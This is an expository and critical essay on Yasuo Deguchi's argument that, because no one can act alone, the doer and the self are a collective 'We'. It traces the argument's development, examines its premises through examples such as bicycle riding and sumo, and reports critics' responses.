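# Yasuo Deguchi's argument from human incapability to the Self-as-We

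## Deguchi's starting point: what people cannot do

The Japanese philosopher Yasuo Deguchi argues that no human being can do anything alone. Someone who sings in an empty house still needs air, a tune somebody composed, and ancestors who passed down a voice. Deguchi concludes that what acts is always the coordinated whole of everything the action needs, which he calls the "We", and that the person is only one part of it. He also takes the self to be whoever acts, so on his view the self is a We and each "I" is a member of it. He calls this view the Self-as-We, and the shift from "I" to "We" the We-turn.

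Deguchi came to these questions from other areas of philosophy. He was born in Osaka in 1962, according to Kyoto University's *International Research Project on Self*, taught at Nagoya Institute of Technology from 1998, and moved to Kyoto University in 2002. He has been professor of philosophy there since 2015. Kyoto University's *Yasuo Deguchi* lists among his fields Kant, the philosophy of probability and statistics, the medieval Zen teacher Dōgen, and the Kyoto School, the twentieth-century movement around the philosopher Kitarō Nishida. The publication list in Kyoto University's *Deguchi, Yasuo* includes an early paper on clinical trials, "Randomise Doctors, Not Patients!" (2001), and "The Way of the Dialetheist" (2008), which he wrote with the philosophers Jay Garfield and Graham Priest. A dialetheist holds that some contradictions are true, and the three looked for such contradictions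 in Buddhist thought. They returned to the subject with Robert Sharf in *What Can't Be Said* (2021). The We-turn grew out of this kind of work, which Deguchi calls "analytic Asian philosophy" and which restates ideas from Asian texts in the terms of contemporary logic and metaphysics.

### How incapability became the first premise

Deguchi presented the Self-as-We in Kyoto in November 2018, before he developed his current argument for it, and he started from East Asian philosophy. In *Self as We and Its Implications for Our Ways of Life*, he proposed a thought experiment to his audience that would revive that tradition's "holistic self", which derives in part from the Buddhist idea of a "true self". He contrasted two views of the self. In the first, the self is an "I" that hands over parts of its action to its body or to a tool but remains the independent agent of its own share, which can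 leave it with a lasting sense of solitude. In the second, the self is the whole system of agents, including the "I", and this system entrusts the action to all of them.

Deguchi recommended the second picture "not for the sake of factual accuracy, but from an ethical standpoint". Switching to it might heal the solitude. His argument gave listeners who were content with the first picture a reason to try the second, but it did not prove the first false.

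For about two years, Deguchi's key word was "entrustment". Kyoto University lists his talks with titles such as "Entrustment and Distribution of Somatic Agency" (October 2018) and "Entrustment of Agency and Self-as-We" (September 2019). The first title on that list to mention what people cannot do is from a talk in September 2020 at a forum of the Science Council of Japan.

A worry about artificial intelligence prompted the new idea. In *生きるための哲学* ("Philosophy for Living"), the slides for that forum, Deguchi discussed the "singularity", the point at which AI overtakes the human intellect. He argued that Western philosophers have tended to treat a human being as a bundle of functions, led by intellect for Descartes and Kant, feeling for Hume, and will for Schopenhauer and Nietzsche. Every human function is finite, so something that outdoes it is always possible in principle. If human worth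 lies in these functions, a machine that surpasses them all makes people entirely replaceable, an outcome Deguchi called "human unemployment". He instead located the irreplaceable part of a person in inability. "I" cannot move even a finger, he wrote, without the support of other people, society, the ecosystem and the physical Earth, and to be human is essentially to be supported in this way.

This is an incomplete answer to the worry about machines. A robot cannot move a finger alone either, since it needs electricity and a manufacturer, so the inability to act alone does not set people apart from robots. But the remark about the finger does not depend on that worry, and it is the part Deguchi kept. Over the next two years he regularly used the title "From Capability to Incapability" for lectures, in Japanese and in English, to audiences ranging from business leaders to welfare volunteers.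 The abstract of his 2023 talk *"WE-Turn" of Freedom to "WE-Standard" for Ethics of AI and Robots* refers to a keynote at Osaka University in August 2022, where he had discussed the "fundamental incapability of single action" together with the We-turn. That November he gave a talk titled "From Fundamental Incapability to WE-turn", in which incapability is the premise and the We-turn is the result.

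Deguchi's argument was halfway through its change when he gave the Japanese lecture *WEターン* ("WE-turn") in January 2023 (Deguchi 2023). He began from the inability to act alone and reasoned to a collective doer and a collective self, but he still relied partly on entrustment. He argued that because "I" cannot fully control the other agents that an action needs, "I" must entrust part of the agency to them, with no guarantee that they will accept it, and that the We is the system that arises from this entrusting.

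The book *AI親友論*, whose title Kyoto University renders as "AI Best Friend", followed in July 2023, and the English chapter "From Incapability to We-Turn" came out that November. Deguchi's article "The WE-turn of Action: Principles" (2025) is the most careful statement of the argument so far. Its companion, "The WE-turn of Values: Principles" (2025), covers goodness, responsibility, rights, well-being and freedom.

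In the 2025 article, the We no longer depends on entrustment. It consists of all the agents that the action needs, properly coordinated. This is arguably an improvement, because entrusting sounds like something that a person does. If "I" must entrust before there is a We, then "I" seems to have done at least one thing without a We.

Incapability had appeared in Deguchi's public work by September 2020 and had become the first premise of a derivation by January 2023 at the latest, probably some months earlier. Deguchi held the conclusion before either date. Readers therefore have reason to examine closely the premises that connect the inability to the We, because he already knew what he wanted them to support. This order is not an objection to the argument itself, since philosophers often find their reasons after their views.

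### Dekinasa and the first incapability thesis

"Incapability" translates the Japanese *dekinasa*, an abstract noun from *dekinai*, "cannot do". It is a plain word, closer to "can't-do-ness" than to a technical philosophical term. In the 2023 lecture, Deguchi introduced it with three examples: I cannot fly, I cannot live forever, and I cannot do anything alone.

Deguchi calls an incapability "fundamental" when every human being has it and no effort will overcome it. Mortality is his plain example. Most inabilities are not fundamental, such as being unable to swim, since some people can swim and others can learn. Deguchi has sometimes classed the inability to fly as fundamental too. That case is less clear, since nobody can fly unaided but anyone can take a plane, and his argument does not depend on how it is classified.

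The inability to act alone resembles mortality in that everyone shares it. Mortality is simply a limit, since nobody lives forever even with help, but people sing, walk and make decisions all day long. If no one can do these things alone and they still get done, something besides the individual must contribute every time. Deguchi therefore describes this incapability as "open" to the We, because it points beyond the person who has it. For that reason he gives it a positive value, which the English word tends to hide by suggesting a defect. He does not mean disability, since the strongest athlete is as incapable in this sense as anyone else.

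The 2025 article turns the observation into a premise, the first incapability thesis, which Deguchi words as "No individual can perform ones' somatic action alone." The article does not use a second thesis, which concerns control over the other agents. The first thesis depends on a few terms that Deguchi uses more broadly than most people would.

A somatic action is an action done with the body, such as singing. Deguchi also counts thinking, intending and deciding, because he holds that none of them can take place without bodily activity. The thesis therefore covers much more than moving one's limbs.

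For Deguchi, an agent is anything that contributes to an action, "whether intentional or merely causal". When someone sings, the singer is an agent, and so is the air that carries the sound, though Deguchi does not mean that air has purposes. He does not insist that agents in this sense are among the basic things that exist. He thinks the argument works both for an Aristotelian who believes they are and for a follower of Hume who does not, provided that the notion helps to explain how actions come about. He calls this policy "metaphysical minimalism".

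An affordance is the support that an agent gives to an action. The air affords singing by filling the lungs and carrying the note, whether or not the singer thinks about it. The term comes from the psychologist J. J. Gibson, who used it for what an environment offers an animal. On Deguchi's reading, Gibson requires the animal to perceive the affordance. Deguchi drops this condition, as he must, because most of what an action depends on goes unnoticed.

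Given these definitions, the most important word is "alone." Deguchi denies that anyone jogs or sings without any contribution from anything else. He accepts that a woman can jog alone in the ordinary sense of having no companion, and that a baseball game or a chorus needs several people in a way that a solo does not. He supports his claim with the example of a bicycle ride and invites the reader to extend it to every other action.

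Taken in this sense, the thesis is hard to dispute, because refuting it would require an action for which a person needs nothing outside himself or herself, not even air or ground. It is also modest, since even a firm believer in the self-sufficient individual can accept that singing needs air. The first incapability thesis does not contain the controversial further claim that whatever an action needs has a share in doing it. By calling the air an "agent", Deguchi may make the step from the thesis to that claim look smaller than it is.

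### What comes from East Asian thought

Deguchi draws on East Asian sources for both the starting point and the conclusion of his argument. The conclusion owes most to the "true self", an old Buddhist theme that Nishida and other members of the Kyoto School took up again. In the 2018 talk, Deguchi described this self as holistic, embodied and non-dual. It is one with the universe, people encounter it more in bodily action than in introspection, and it does not depend on a division into opposites, even that between self and other. He contrasted it with the "strong self" of early modern European philosophy, which replaced God as what constitutes the world.

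The premise has a separate history. In 2020 Deguchi placed the idea that people are precious because they are weak in a tradition of "holy fools". He named the muddled simpleton of the *Laozi*, the Daoist classic; the bodhisattva Never Disparaging of the Lotus Sutra, who bows to everyone he meets and is abused for it; and the "blockhead" whom the modern poet Kenji Miyazawa wished to become. In 2021 he gave several talks on the discovery of an "incapable I" in Japanese Buddhism. One dealt with *nembutsu*, the practice of calling on the name of a Buddha, through which believers have often sought a salvation they cannot reach by their own powers.

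None of this appears among the premises. The bibliography of the 2025 article has seven entries: Deguchi's companion paper, Hegel, Heidegger, Kierkegaard, a book on Kierkegaard, the psychologist Ulric Neisser and the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider. It lists no sutra and nothing by Nishida. Deguchi sets out the incapability thesis and the other assumptions one at a time, and illustrates them with bicycles and sumo wrestling.

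This approach lets readers assess the argument even if they have never felt at one with the universe. If they were simply told that the true self is like that, they could only take it on trust or leave it. Here they can ask whether anyone has ever sung without air, and can accept one assumption while rejecting the next. The tradition may explain why Deguchi thought of the argument, but the argument does not depend on it.

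Premises of this kind support only a self as large as a particular action requires. That self is much larger than an individual, but it is not obviously the self Deguchi began with in 2018, which is one with the universe.

### The discussion in English

Until recently, Deguchi had published the argument almost entirely in Japanese, so few people outside Japan could test it in print. The main discussion in English is a 2025 special issue of the journal *Open Philosophy*, guest-edited by Rein Raud of Tallinn University. At the editors' request, Deguchi wrote *The WE-turn of Action* for the issue to summarise his main tenets. Invited authors then received versions of the text and wrote responses, six of which appear alongside the article. One, for example, compares the Self-as-We with Nishida's philosophy, and another treats it as a social ontology for a world no longer centred on human beings.

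The Kyoto Institute of Philosophy, which Deguchi helps to run, funded his article and at least two of the replies. He spoke at the institute's founding symposium in January 2024, and Kyoto University's *Humanities for a Multilayered Society of Values* (2025), the announcement of a seminar that November, names him as the institute's co-representative director and as dean of the university's Graduate School of Letters. Deguchi's article discloses the funding, and invited replies are normal for a special issue. The criticisms in the replies should be judged on their content. But the number of replies is weak evidence of how widely philosophers have taken up the idea, because the replies were invited and the institute funded some of them.

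## From "no one acts alone" to "We" as the doer

Deguchi's standard example is a bicycle ride, which he picks because it looks like something one person does. He starts with the rider, who has to ride properly, and then adds everything else needed to arrive safely. The tyres must hold air and the chain must stay on. There must be roads and signals, and people to maintain them. Somebody invented the bicycle, others improved it, and factories, distributors and local shops now supply it, so the list includes many people who died long ago. The ride also needs oxygen, atmospheric pressure and gravity.

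Not all of these agents mean to help. In the 2023 chapter in *Meta-Science*, Zwitter and Dome's collection on science and meaning, Deguchi distinguishes support that is intentional, unintentional, "counter-intentional" and non-intentional. Most people who repair a road have no particular cyclist in mind, and gravity has no intentions. Counter-intentional support comes from people who would rather stop the ride but contribute to it anyway. Deguchi gives no example, but a motorists' lobby that wants bicycles off the road would provide such support if its campaign got the road resurfaced.

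For an action to be possible, all the agents it needs must be present and suit one another. Smooth riding is impossible if the tyres do not match the road surface, however good the tyres and the road may be. Deguchi uses "multi-agent system" to mean the coordinated whole of all the agents an action needs. (Computer scientists use the phrase differently, for groups of AI programs.) An agent belongs to the system if and only if the action needs it.

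Deguchi accepts that the members play different parts and that the rider's is the most central. He calls them equal in that the action needs every one of them. In the 2023 chapter he also says the system distributes the action among its members, making each a "partial doer". These include the bicycle, the road and the atmosphere, which take part without being able to know it.

### The derivation

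To get from what the ride needs to who does the riding, Deguchi uses three premises:

1. No individual can perform a somatic action, such as riding or singing, alone (the first incapability thesis).
2. The doer of a somatic action is the agent that is both necessary and sufficient for it.
3. A doer need not be conscious of what it does (doer-externalism).

Therefore the doer of a somatic action is the We, the multi-agent system that includes the "I", and not the "I" by itself.

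The rider is necessary for the ride but not sufficient. The whole system is both, because the ride happens if and only if everything is in place. If a doer must be both necessary and sufficient, the system is the doer. This inference doesn't need doer-externalism, which Deguchi includes to answer the objection that a system without a mind cannot do anything.

Critics in the special issue raised some of the objections that follow. Those without an attribution do not come from the published replies.

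The incapability thesis does not by itself establish that "We" is the doer. The thesis is that no individual is sufficient for an action. If a doer must be sufficient, then no individual is the doer, but the doer could still be something larger, or there could be no doer at all. Deguchi also needs the premise that the whole system counts as one agent in its own right.

Two published critics who compare Deguchi with Nishida object instead that it is unclear in what sense the incapability is "fundamental". They grant that Deguchi does not derive it from anything more basic. They suggest that Nishida would have asked why nobody can act alone and traced the answer to a contradiction in the world itself. They also doubt that anything about values follows from the bicycle example if it only shows that a ride presupposes various physical, historical and social facts. By Deguchi's definition, everyone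 shares the incapability and nobody can overcome it, but the definition does not explain why. The derivation of the doer only requires that the incapability exists, so the objection has more force against the later steps, where Deguchi draws conclusions about values.

### What kind of thing the We is

Deguchi has changed his mind about what a multi-agent system is. In the 2023 chapter, he describes it as an abstract entity that has no weight, colour or mind but does have causal power. He compares it to an ecosystem, which sustains the species that live in it. Abstractness and causal power are an odd combination, since the usual examples of abstract entities, such as numbers, do not cause anything. An ecosystem also seems a poor example of something weightless, since it would weigh as much as everything in it.

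By 2025 Deguchi leaves open whether the system is an abstract entity, a sum with the agents as its parts, or merely a device for explaining actions. He applies the same "metaphysical minimalism" to agents. His reason is practical, since he offers the We as a "guideline" for living and wants people with different views about what exists to be able to follow it.

The change rids Deguchi of a doubtful commitment but weakens his conclusion. If the system is only an explanatory device, then "the We rides the bicycle" is one useful description, and a person who finds "I ride, with a great deal of help" just as useful has no reason to switch. Deguchi could answer that the "I" may be only a device too, so the individual gains no advantage. But a choice between two useful descriptions is closer to what he offered in 2018, when he recommended the We on ethical grounds, than to a proof about who the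 doer is.

Deguchi reaches the pronoun by elimination in the 2023 chapter. The system includes the "I" whose action it supports, which rules out "you", "she", "it" and "they". It is the subject of the action, which rules out "me" and "us". That leaves "I" and "We", and only "We" is both plural, because it has many members, and singular, because they form one group. He later adds that a multi-agent system with no "I" in it is an impersonal "They". "We" therefore marks the presence of someone who can say "I". In everyday speech it also suggests that the members are on the same side, but nothing in the derivation supports that, and the members include the motorists' lobby.

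### Sumo and the necessary and sufficient doer

The argument depends mainly on the premise that a doer must be both necessary and sufficient for the action. Deguchi considers this "fairly obvious" and illustrates it with sumo. One wrestler is not sufficient for a bout, since a man who goes through the motions without an opponent is performing "one-person sumo", a comic act. Two wrestlers and a spectator are more than necessary, since the bout can take place without the spectator. The two wrestlers together are both necessary and sufficient, so Deguchi concludes that the pair is the doer.

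By the standard of the bicycle ride, however, the two wrestlers are not enough either, because they also need a ring, air, gravity and the people who handed down the rules. "The pair" sounds like the right answer because anyone who asks who is wrestling takes those things for granted. If we take the road and gravity for granted in the same way, the answer to "who is riding the bicycle?" is the rider. Applying the bicycle standard to sumo would mean that the clay of the ring is also doing the wrestling, which is not obviously true. The sumo example therefore supports the premise only on a narrower standard than the one Deguchi needs for his conclusion.

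The version in the 2023 chapter avoids this inconsistency. There Deguchi supposes that an action needs exactly two agents and that a third is irrelevant to it. Neither of the two is the doer alone, and the group of three includes an agent the action doesn't need, so the doer is the pair. Since he stipulates that the action needs nothing else, the example can't be faulted for leaving out a ring or gravity. But the argument persuades mainly if the reader pictures two people. If the two agents are a singer and the air, many readers will say that the singer sings and the air carries the sound.

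These readers distinguish doing something from being a condition for it. A fire needs both oxygen and a match, but an investigator who asks what started it wants to hear about the match. Deguchi could reply that this reflects the investigator's interests, since the fire needed both equally. That is true, but two things an action needs equally can still contribute to it in very different ways. Someone who says "I rode to work" doesn't mean that she supplied everything the ride needed, such as the road. The rider steers, brakes, watches the traffic and could decide to get off. These are ordinary reasons to call her the doer, and none of them requires her to be sufficient for the ride on her own.

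Someone who thinks individuals are doers can therefore accept everything Deguchi says about bicycles and still reject the premise. Deguchi has shown that no individual meets his standard for being a doer, but he still needs to argue that the standard is right, and his sumo example does not do this.

### A doer without a mind

The typical doer is a human being, who usually intends the action and has a sense of doing it. The We has no mind on any interpretation Deguchi allows, so he has to explain how it can be a doer. He admits that he probably cannot convince someone who takes it as an axiom that doers are conscious. He hopes instead to relieve what he calls an "externalism allergy".

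Deguchi needs the claim that something incapable of awareness can be a doer, because the We can never be aware of anything. His wording makes doer-externalism look milder than it is. He says that a doer need not always be aware of what it is doing, and most people would agree, since a driver on a familiar road may arrive with no memory of the last few turns. But the driver could have paid attention, so the example does not support the stronger claim.

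He supports the stronger claim with a 1960 article on "man-computer symbiosis" by the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, who predicted that a partnership of human brains and computers "will think as no human brain has ever thought". Deguchi takes the partnership to be the thinker, though Licklider did not suppose that it had a consciousness of its own. In the 2023 chapter, Deguchi adds a more everyday example. He says that anyone willing to say that the driver and the car together do the driving is already a doer-externalist.

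Deguchi wants to show that an engineer could treat a system as a doer without believing, as an animist might, that there are spirits in the machinery. He does not claim that Licklider was right, but one sentence from a forecast is weak evidence even for this more modest point. People say that a company is "thinking about" a merger without supposing that anything but its staff thinks, and Licklider may have been writing in the same way.

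Deguchi also puts two limits on doer-externalism. Being a doer is not grounds for calling a system conscious, and only systems that necessarily include a conscious being can be doers. Without the second limit, a typhoon would be a doer and the storm its action, and "action" would mean little more than "something that causes something". A typhoon does not qualify because it can occur with nobody present, whereas a bicycle ride requires a rider.

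The limits exclude typhoons, but they do not separate a person's actions from other processes in the person's body. Digesting lunch involves a conscious being, along with the food, the bacteria in the gut and the farmer who grew the vegetables, but it is not normally an action. In the 2023 chapter, Deguchi sensibly excludes such cases by saying that without an intention there is only "mere activity". But if an intention is what makes the ride an action, then the rider, who has the intention, seems to be more than one necessary agent among many. Deguchi answers that the We also does the intending, as well as the thinking and deciding. This answer relies on the same disputed standard for being a doer, so it will not persuade anyone who rejected that standard when it was applied to bicycles.

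### Which agents belong to the We

Deguchi says that it is simple to determine what belongs to a multi-agent system, because the system includes every agent the action needs and no others. This rule works badly when agents have substitutes. If the rider's bicycle had been in the repair shop, a borrowed one would have done, so the ride needed a bicycle but not this particular one. The same is true of the particular road and most of the workers in the factory. If we leave out everything replaceable, we are left with roughly the rider, the air and gravity, which are each necessary but not sufficient together for a ride.

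One repair is to ask what this particular ride needed, on this bicycle and along this road. That fits Deguchi's view that a different We appears with each action, but it does not cover every case. Suppose two friends hold the saddle while a child learns to ride, and either is strong enough to do it alone. The ride needs neither friend in particular, so by Deguchi's rule neither belongs to the We, yet the child would fall if both let go. He could instead define the We as a group of agents that is enough for the action and contains nobody superfluous. But there would then be two such groups, one with each friend, and he would have to say which is riding the bicycle.

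Membership in the We also depends on how one describes the action. Traffic signals may well be necessary for Deguchi's rider to arrive safely, but they may not be necessary for simply riding a bicycle, since someone who rides into a ditch has done that too.

It is even harder to say where the system ends. In the 2023 chapter, Deguchi counts generations of bicycle manufacturing, the natural world and even the "celestial system in the Earth's neighborhood" as part of what rides the bicycle. The inventor of the bicycle had parents, who needed food, which depended on the Sun. If everything a necessary agent needs is also necessary, the ride depends on a large part of the past, and so does every other action. The doer of a song and the doer of a bicycle ride would then share nearly all their members.

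Deguchi holds that each of these systems has a real boundary, but that nobody can know exactly where it is, since there will be counterexamples just outside any line someone draws. A boundary can exist without being known, just as a definite number of leaves fell in Kyoto last autumn though nobody knows how many. But we know what would make a count of the leaves correct, and Deguchi does not say what fixes the edge of a We. We would also expect to find counterexamples outside every line if there were no boundary.

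The system has no obvious inner limit either. In the abstract of a 2023 talk, Deguchi extends the incapability to each member's share of an action and calls the members "infinitesimal agents". The rider cannot do even their own part alone, because it takes muscles, nerves, oxygen and ancestors, and the muscles depend on other agents. Each member is thus a smaller system inside the larger one, and no agent at any level does its part alone.

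One published critic, who approaches the Self-as-We as a social ontology (a theory of what groups and institutions are), suggests another way to pick out its members, borrowed from the philosopher Raimo Tuomela. Tuomela distinguishes an "I-mode", in which people act as private individuals, from a "we-mode", in which they act as members of a group and accept its values and rules. The doctor, nurses and driver of an ambulance crew are in the we-mode during their shift. Tuomela had only human beings in mind, but the critic extends the idea to the vehicle, the stretchers, the medicines and the white coats. A van becomes an ambulance when someone paints and equips it, much as a person with a medical degree takes on the role of doctor by putting on the coat. The van does not choose its role, but the critic points out that a conscript does not choose to become a soldier either. If a gang poses as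 an ambulance crew to free a prisoner, the deception depends mostly on the vehicle and the uniforms.

On this proposal, a thing belongs to the We if the situation has given it a role that narrows what it can do next. Empty streets at dawn help the ambulance arrive in time, but they have taken on no role, so they are not members. The proposal looks more like a replacement for Deguchi's rule than a complement to his theory, which is how the critic presents it. The patient may well need the empty streets, and by Deguchi's rule they would then be members. Neither gravity nor the inventor who died a century ago takes on a role when somebody gets on a bicycle. The proposal gives the We a boundary that people can find, but it excludes many of the members that made the bicycle example striking.

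### Whether a human being must be present

The same critic thinks Deguchi should drop the requirement of a conscious, and normally human, member, and sides with two more radical thinkers. The political theorist Jane Bennett regards agency as spread across assemblages of human and non-human things, none of which is in charge. Mercedes Valmisa, who works on the philosophy of action, counts everything that anything does as an action, so all entities are actors and even intentional actions come from whole networks. Deguchi's position is still human-centred compared with theirs.

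The critic argues that every account of an action comes from some point of view. When animals eat the fruit of a tree and drop the seeds elsewhere, we can say that the tree has spread its offspring or that the animals have found food. Neither description is more correct, and a hunter or a gardener would give yet another. A bicycle ride would also look different from the bicycle's position. The critic accepts that the human requirement helps explain actions as humans see them, but thinks it makes the theory less useful as a general account of a world with many other participants.

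Deguchi imposed the requirement so that typhoons would not count as doers, and the fruit tree example does not remove that worry. If everything that happens is an action by someone or something, we will want a new word for what a cyclist does and a storm does not. Bennett and Valmisa can accept this consequence, but Deguchi cannot, because he wants to say who performs human actions.

The requirement is also less restricted to humans than the critic suggests. Deguchi writes of "conscious entities and humans in particular", which leaves it unclear whether a dog crossing a field could belong to a system that counts as a doer. He allows that conscious entities may include artificial imitations of living things, so a system with a robot or an AI in the dog's place could also qualify.

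The critic is right that the requirement fits poorly with the rest of the theory. Deguchi holds that all members are equal because the action needs each of them. But the ride needs the road as much as it needs the rider, and only the rider's presence allows the system to be a doer. Necessity cannot explain that difference, so Deguchi has to appeal to consciousness, as many of his opponents do when they say that the rider alone is the doer.

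## From the doer to the self, and the place of the individual

Deguchi extends his argument from riding a bicycle to thinking before he turns to the self. Otherwise, a cyclist could accept that a We rides the bicycle but still believe that she alone decided to go out. Deguchi has to deny this, because someone who could think and decide alone would have a good claim to be a self without any We.

### "We think"

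In his 2023 chapter in Zwitter and Dome's collection, Deguchi starts from the fact that brain damage, alcohol and drugs change how people think and feel, and that breathing, posture and pulse affect healthy people too. He generalises from these cases to the assumption that the body always and necessarily influences mental activity. What we call thinking is then the "tip of the iceberg" of something that mind and body do together. If this larger activity is a somatic action, its doer is a We. Deguchi therefore replaces Descartes's "I think" (*cogito*) with "We think" (*cogitamus*).

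In the 2025 article, Deguchi relies on the premise that thinking cannot take place without bodily processes. This is stronger than saying that the body influences thinking, which would not show that thinking is itself bodily. The weather affects every harvest, but that does not make harvesting a kind of weather. Most philosophers today would accept Deguchi's premise, though someone who believes in disembodied souls would not.

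Deguchi may not need to appeal to the body. Thinking also depends on language, and someone who thinks in Japanese relies on generations of earlier speakers. If a thinker must be both necessary and sufficient for the thought, that dependence alone rules out the "I" as the thinker.

Deguchi complains that philosophers admit such dependence but treat everything except the "I" as a mere "influencer". He counts the other factors, including other people's opinions and the media, as equal members of the We that thinks. But a factor can influence a thought without being necessary to it. A newspaper column may encourage a voter who would have voted the same way without it. By Deguchi's rule, the column then does not belong to the We that decided. Language is a much better candidate for membership than most opinions people hear.

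### What stays special to the "I"

The "I" still differs from the other members in two ways. The first, Deguchi holds, is that it always knows it is taking part in thinking while it is doing so. Other people may know this too, as when friends work through a problem together, but they need not.

This claim is too strong. In the 2023 chapter, Deguchi allows that some thinking is subconscious, and nobody is aware of a subconscious thought while having it. In a later set of slides, *人とAIのあるべき関係* ("The Proper Relationship between People and AI"), he softens the claim to say that the "I" is always aware of taking part, or at least can be.

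The "I" is also always among the final deciders. A decision ends a period of indecision, and the "I" must be present when it ends. If a couple decide to buy a flat, both are final deciders, while the parents who taught them to save may have died years ago. In his January 2023 lecture, Deguchi compares the "I" to someone who presses the last button in a long joint process.

In the later slides, Deguchi limits this to decisions that matter seriously for the person's own body, and adds that the "I" *should* be a final decider in such cases. The addition makes sense as a moral demand, since doctors and relatives sometimes make decisions about a patient's body without the patient. But this demand is different from the claim that people always have the final say.

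Deguchi thinks these two privileges explain why people believe in a solitary thinker. In his view, they mistake the one member that is always aware of the thinking for the thinker, and they mistake having a final say for having the only say. The second mistake is easy to recognise. A minister who signs a bill has a final say over it, but would be wrong to claim to have made the law alone. The first is less clearly a mistake. Someone who calls herself the thinker because she is aware of thinking may hold that awareness is what makes a thinker. She is confused only if Deguchi's standard for being a doer is correct.

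### The self as a We

Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about what a self is, and some deny that there is one. In the 2023 chapter Deguchi lists Kant, Hegel and Heidegger among those who identify the self with self-consciousness. He contrasts them with Nietzsche and Freud, who placed at least part of it outside consciousness, in the flesh or the unconscious. Deguchi himself adopts a view he finds in cognitive psychology, that the self is the doer of somatic action, and cites Ulric Neisser's article "Five Kinds of Self-Knowledge" (1988). The Self-as-We then follows in one step:

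1. The doer of a somatic action is the We.
2. The self is the doer of somatic action.

Therefore the self is the We.

The inference is valid, but Deguchi gives little argument for the second premise, and Neisser's work gives it only limited support. Neisser distinguished five kinds of self-knowledge, including one that rests on memory and another on the privacy of experience. His embodied actor is a particular body moving through its surroundings, so it hardly includes other people, such as the inventor of the bicycle. Psychologists who call the self a doer usually assume that the doer is a person. If Deguchi convinces them that the doer is a We, they could give up the second premise instead of accepting his conclusion.

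Deguchi sums up his position as I ∈ We = Self, where "∈" means "is a member of". He contrasts this with Hegel, whom he reads as holding that I = We = Self, so that the individual and the community are the same self. For Deguchi, the "I" is neither the We nor a self, and when it understands its position it sees itself as "a member of self". In the lecture slides, he writes the supposedly independent "I" with the Chinese character 私 and the "I" that belongs to a We in the softer phonetic script, as わたし.

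On this account, my body, perceptions, emotions and will are still mine alone, and I lose only the exclusive claim to my actions. But this division is hard to maintain, because Deguchi also lists having an emotion among the things that a We does. The We has no mind, so when I am afraid, the doer of the fear is something that feels nothing, rather than me, who feels it. This is odder than saying that a mindless system rides a bicycle, because fear, unlike riding, arguably involves little besides feeling.

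Another difficulty is that a new We appears with each action. If the self is the We, then I belong to one self while I cycle to work and to another once I sit down at my desk. The "I" continues from one to the next, and continuing through time is much of what people have wanted a self to do.

### Does incapability make a person irreplaceable?

Deguchi argues that the "I" and the We need each other. The "I" cannot act without a We, and a system without an "I" is only a "They". He also claims that the "I" is indispensable to the We because the "I" is incapable. In the later slides, he bases people's self-esteem on this.

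Incapability does not seem to explain why the individual is indispensable to the We. It explains why singers need help. But if someone could sing without air, a tune or ancestors, the song would still need that singer, and nothing else. Deguchi could answer that without incapability there would be no We for anyone to be indispensable to. That is true, but it makes incapability a precondition of the We and leaves open what the "I" contributes to it.

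Air is as necessary to my singing as I am, so being necessary does not set me apart from it. Incapability does not set me apart either, because Deguchi now extends both incapability theses to every agent, including robots, AI systems and the We itself.

Only the definition of "We" gives the "I" a special place, and a definition cannot show that anybody matters. If we called any system with a bicycle in it a "Cycle", bicycles would be indispensable to Cycles by definition. Moreover, the definition of "We" requires an "I" but not any particular person. If a courier loses her job and someone else takes over her round, a We still delivers the parcels.

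Deguchi could reply that a different courier makes a different delivery, with a different We. But a different bicycle would also make it a different delivery, so by that reasoning every bicycle is irreplaceable too. And if the courier worries about whether anyone will need her tomorrow, it is little comfort that nobody else could have made yesterday's deliveries.

The two privileges of the "I" would give Deguchi a better argument that people are irreplaceable, since nobody else can be aware of my thinking from the inside or make up my mind in my place. But these are things I can do, and he wanted to base the argument on what people cannot do.

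### The limits of control

The second incapability thesis is that no individual can fully control the other agents that their action needs. Deguchi thinks this thesis matters for how people become aware of the We as their self. The 2023 chapter distinguishes this awareness from the Self-as-We itself, which holds whether or not anybody notices it. Deguchi compares the unnoticed We to a silent organ such as the liver.

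Deguchi supports the second thesis in the January 2023 lecture with examples of three kinds of agent. A machine may break down however carefully people maintain it. No dictator completely controls other people, and no civilisation completely controls nature. In the later slides he adds that both incapability theses are too basic to prove and that examples can only illustrate them.

Few people would claim full control over anything, so the thesis is easy to accept. It is harder to see how it leads people to regard themselves as members of a We. Failure is one plausible way, since a cyclist can ignore her chain while it works but notices that she was relying on it when it comes off. The entrusting that Deguchi described in the lecture may also help, because someone who knows she has entrusted part of an action to others has begun to see the action as shared.

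The same experience can also lead people to a narrower view of the self. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus observed that we do not fully control our bodies, property or reputation, and concluded that none of them is truly our own. He advised people to identify with their judgements and choices instead. A sailor who cannot control the wind may respect it without thinking of it as part of the self she belongs to. Together, the two incapability theses show that I depend on things that may fail me, but a separate individual could depend on such things too.

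### The plurality inside the individual

The rider cannot do even her own part of the ride alone. That part depends on a smaller system, which Deguchi calls the first of four layers of the "I". Like a We, this system has many members and a boundary that nobody can locate exactly, but it is not a We, because it contains only parts of an "I" and no separate "I".

The first layer of the "I" is a problem for Deguchi's argument. It includes everything the rider's part needs, even the oxygen outside her body, so it is both necessary and sufficient for that part. By Deguchi's own standard, that makes it the doer of the pedalling. Someone who believes in individual doers could agree that the We rides and I pedal. Deguchi can reply that this "I" is already plural and extends beyond the skin, so it is not the individual his opponent had in mind. But it is still an "I", and it is itself a doer, not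 only a member of one.

The second layer is the "I" as it appears in a single conscious experience, and Deguchi uses pain as his model for it. He pictures consciousness as two arrows, one from the "I" to an object and the other from the object to the "I". When I am in pain, the pain comes to me, and through it I attend to what hurts. He calls this "I" the "aching me".

On Deguchi's account, pain evolved as an alarm that makes an animal quickly escape threats such as predators. Representing the body as a single thing with a sharp boundary helps the animal escape, because it can then move its whole body at once and distinguish its body from whatever threatens it. He thinks squid and octopuses also have at least a prototype of this layer.

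The aching me therefore feels single and separate, while the layer beneath it is plural and has no clear edge. Deguchi concludes that this feeling hides the plurality. He calls the feeling a "natural illusion", by analogy with what Hume scholars call natural beliefs. The illusion is useful, and nobody can simply choose to stop having it.

This explains well why the Self-as-We seems strange even to people who accept each step of the argument. But "illusion" may be the wrong word. If I burn my hand, the pain correctly locates the damage in this body and not in the road. An animal that misjudged where its body ended would not escape danger for long. The feeling misleads only people who conclude from it that the body is the doer of everything it takes part in, and pain alone doesn't support that conclusion.

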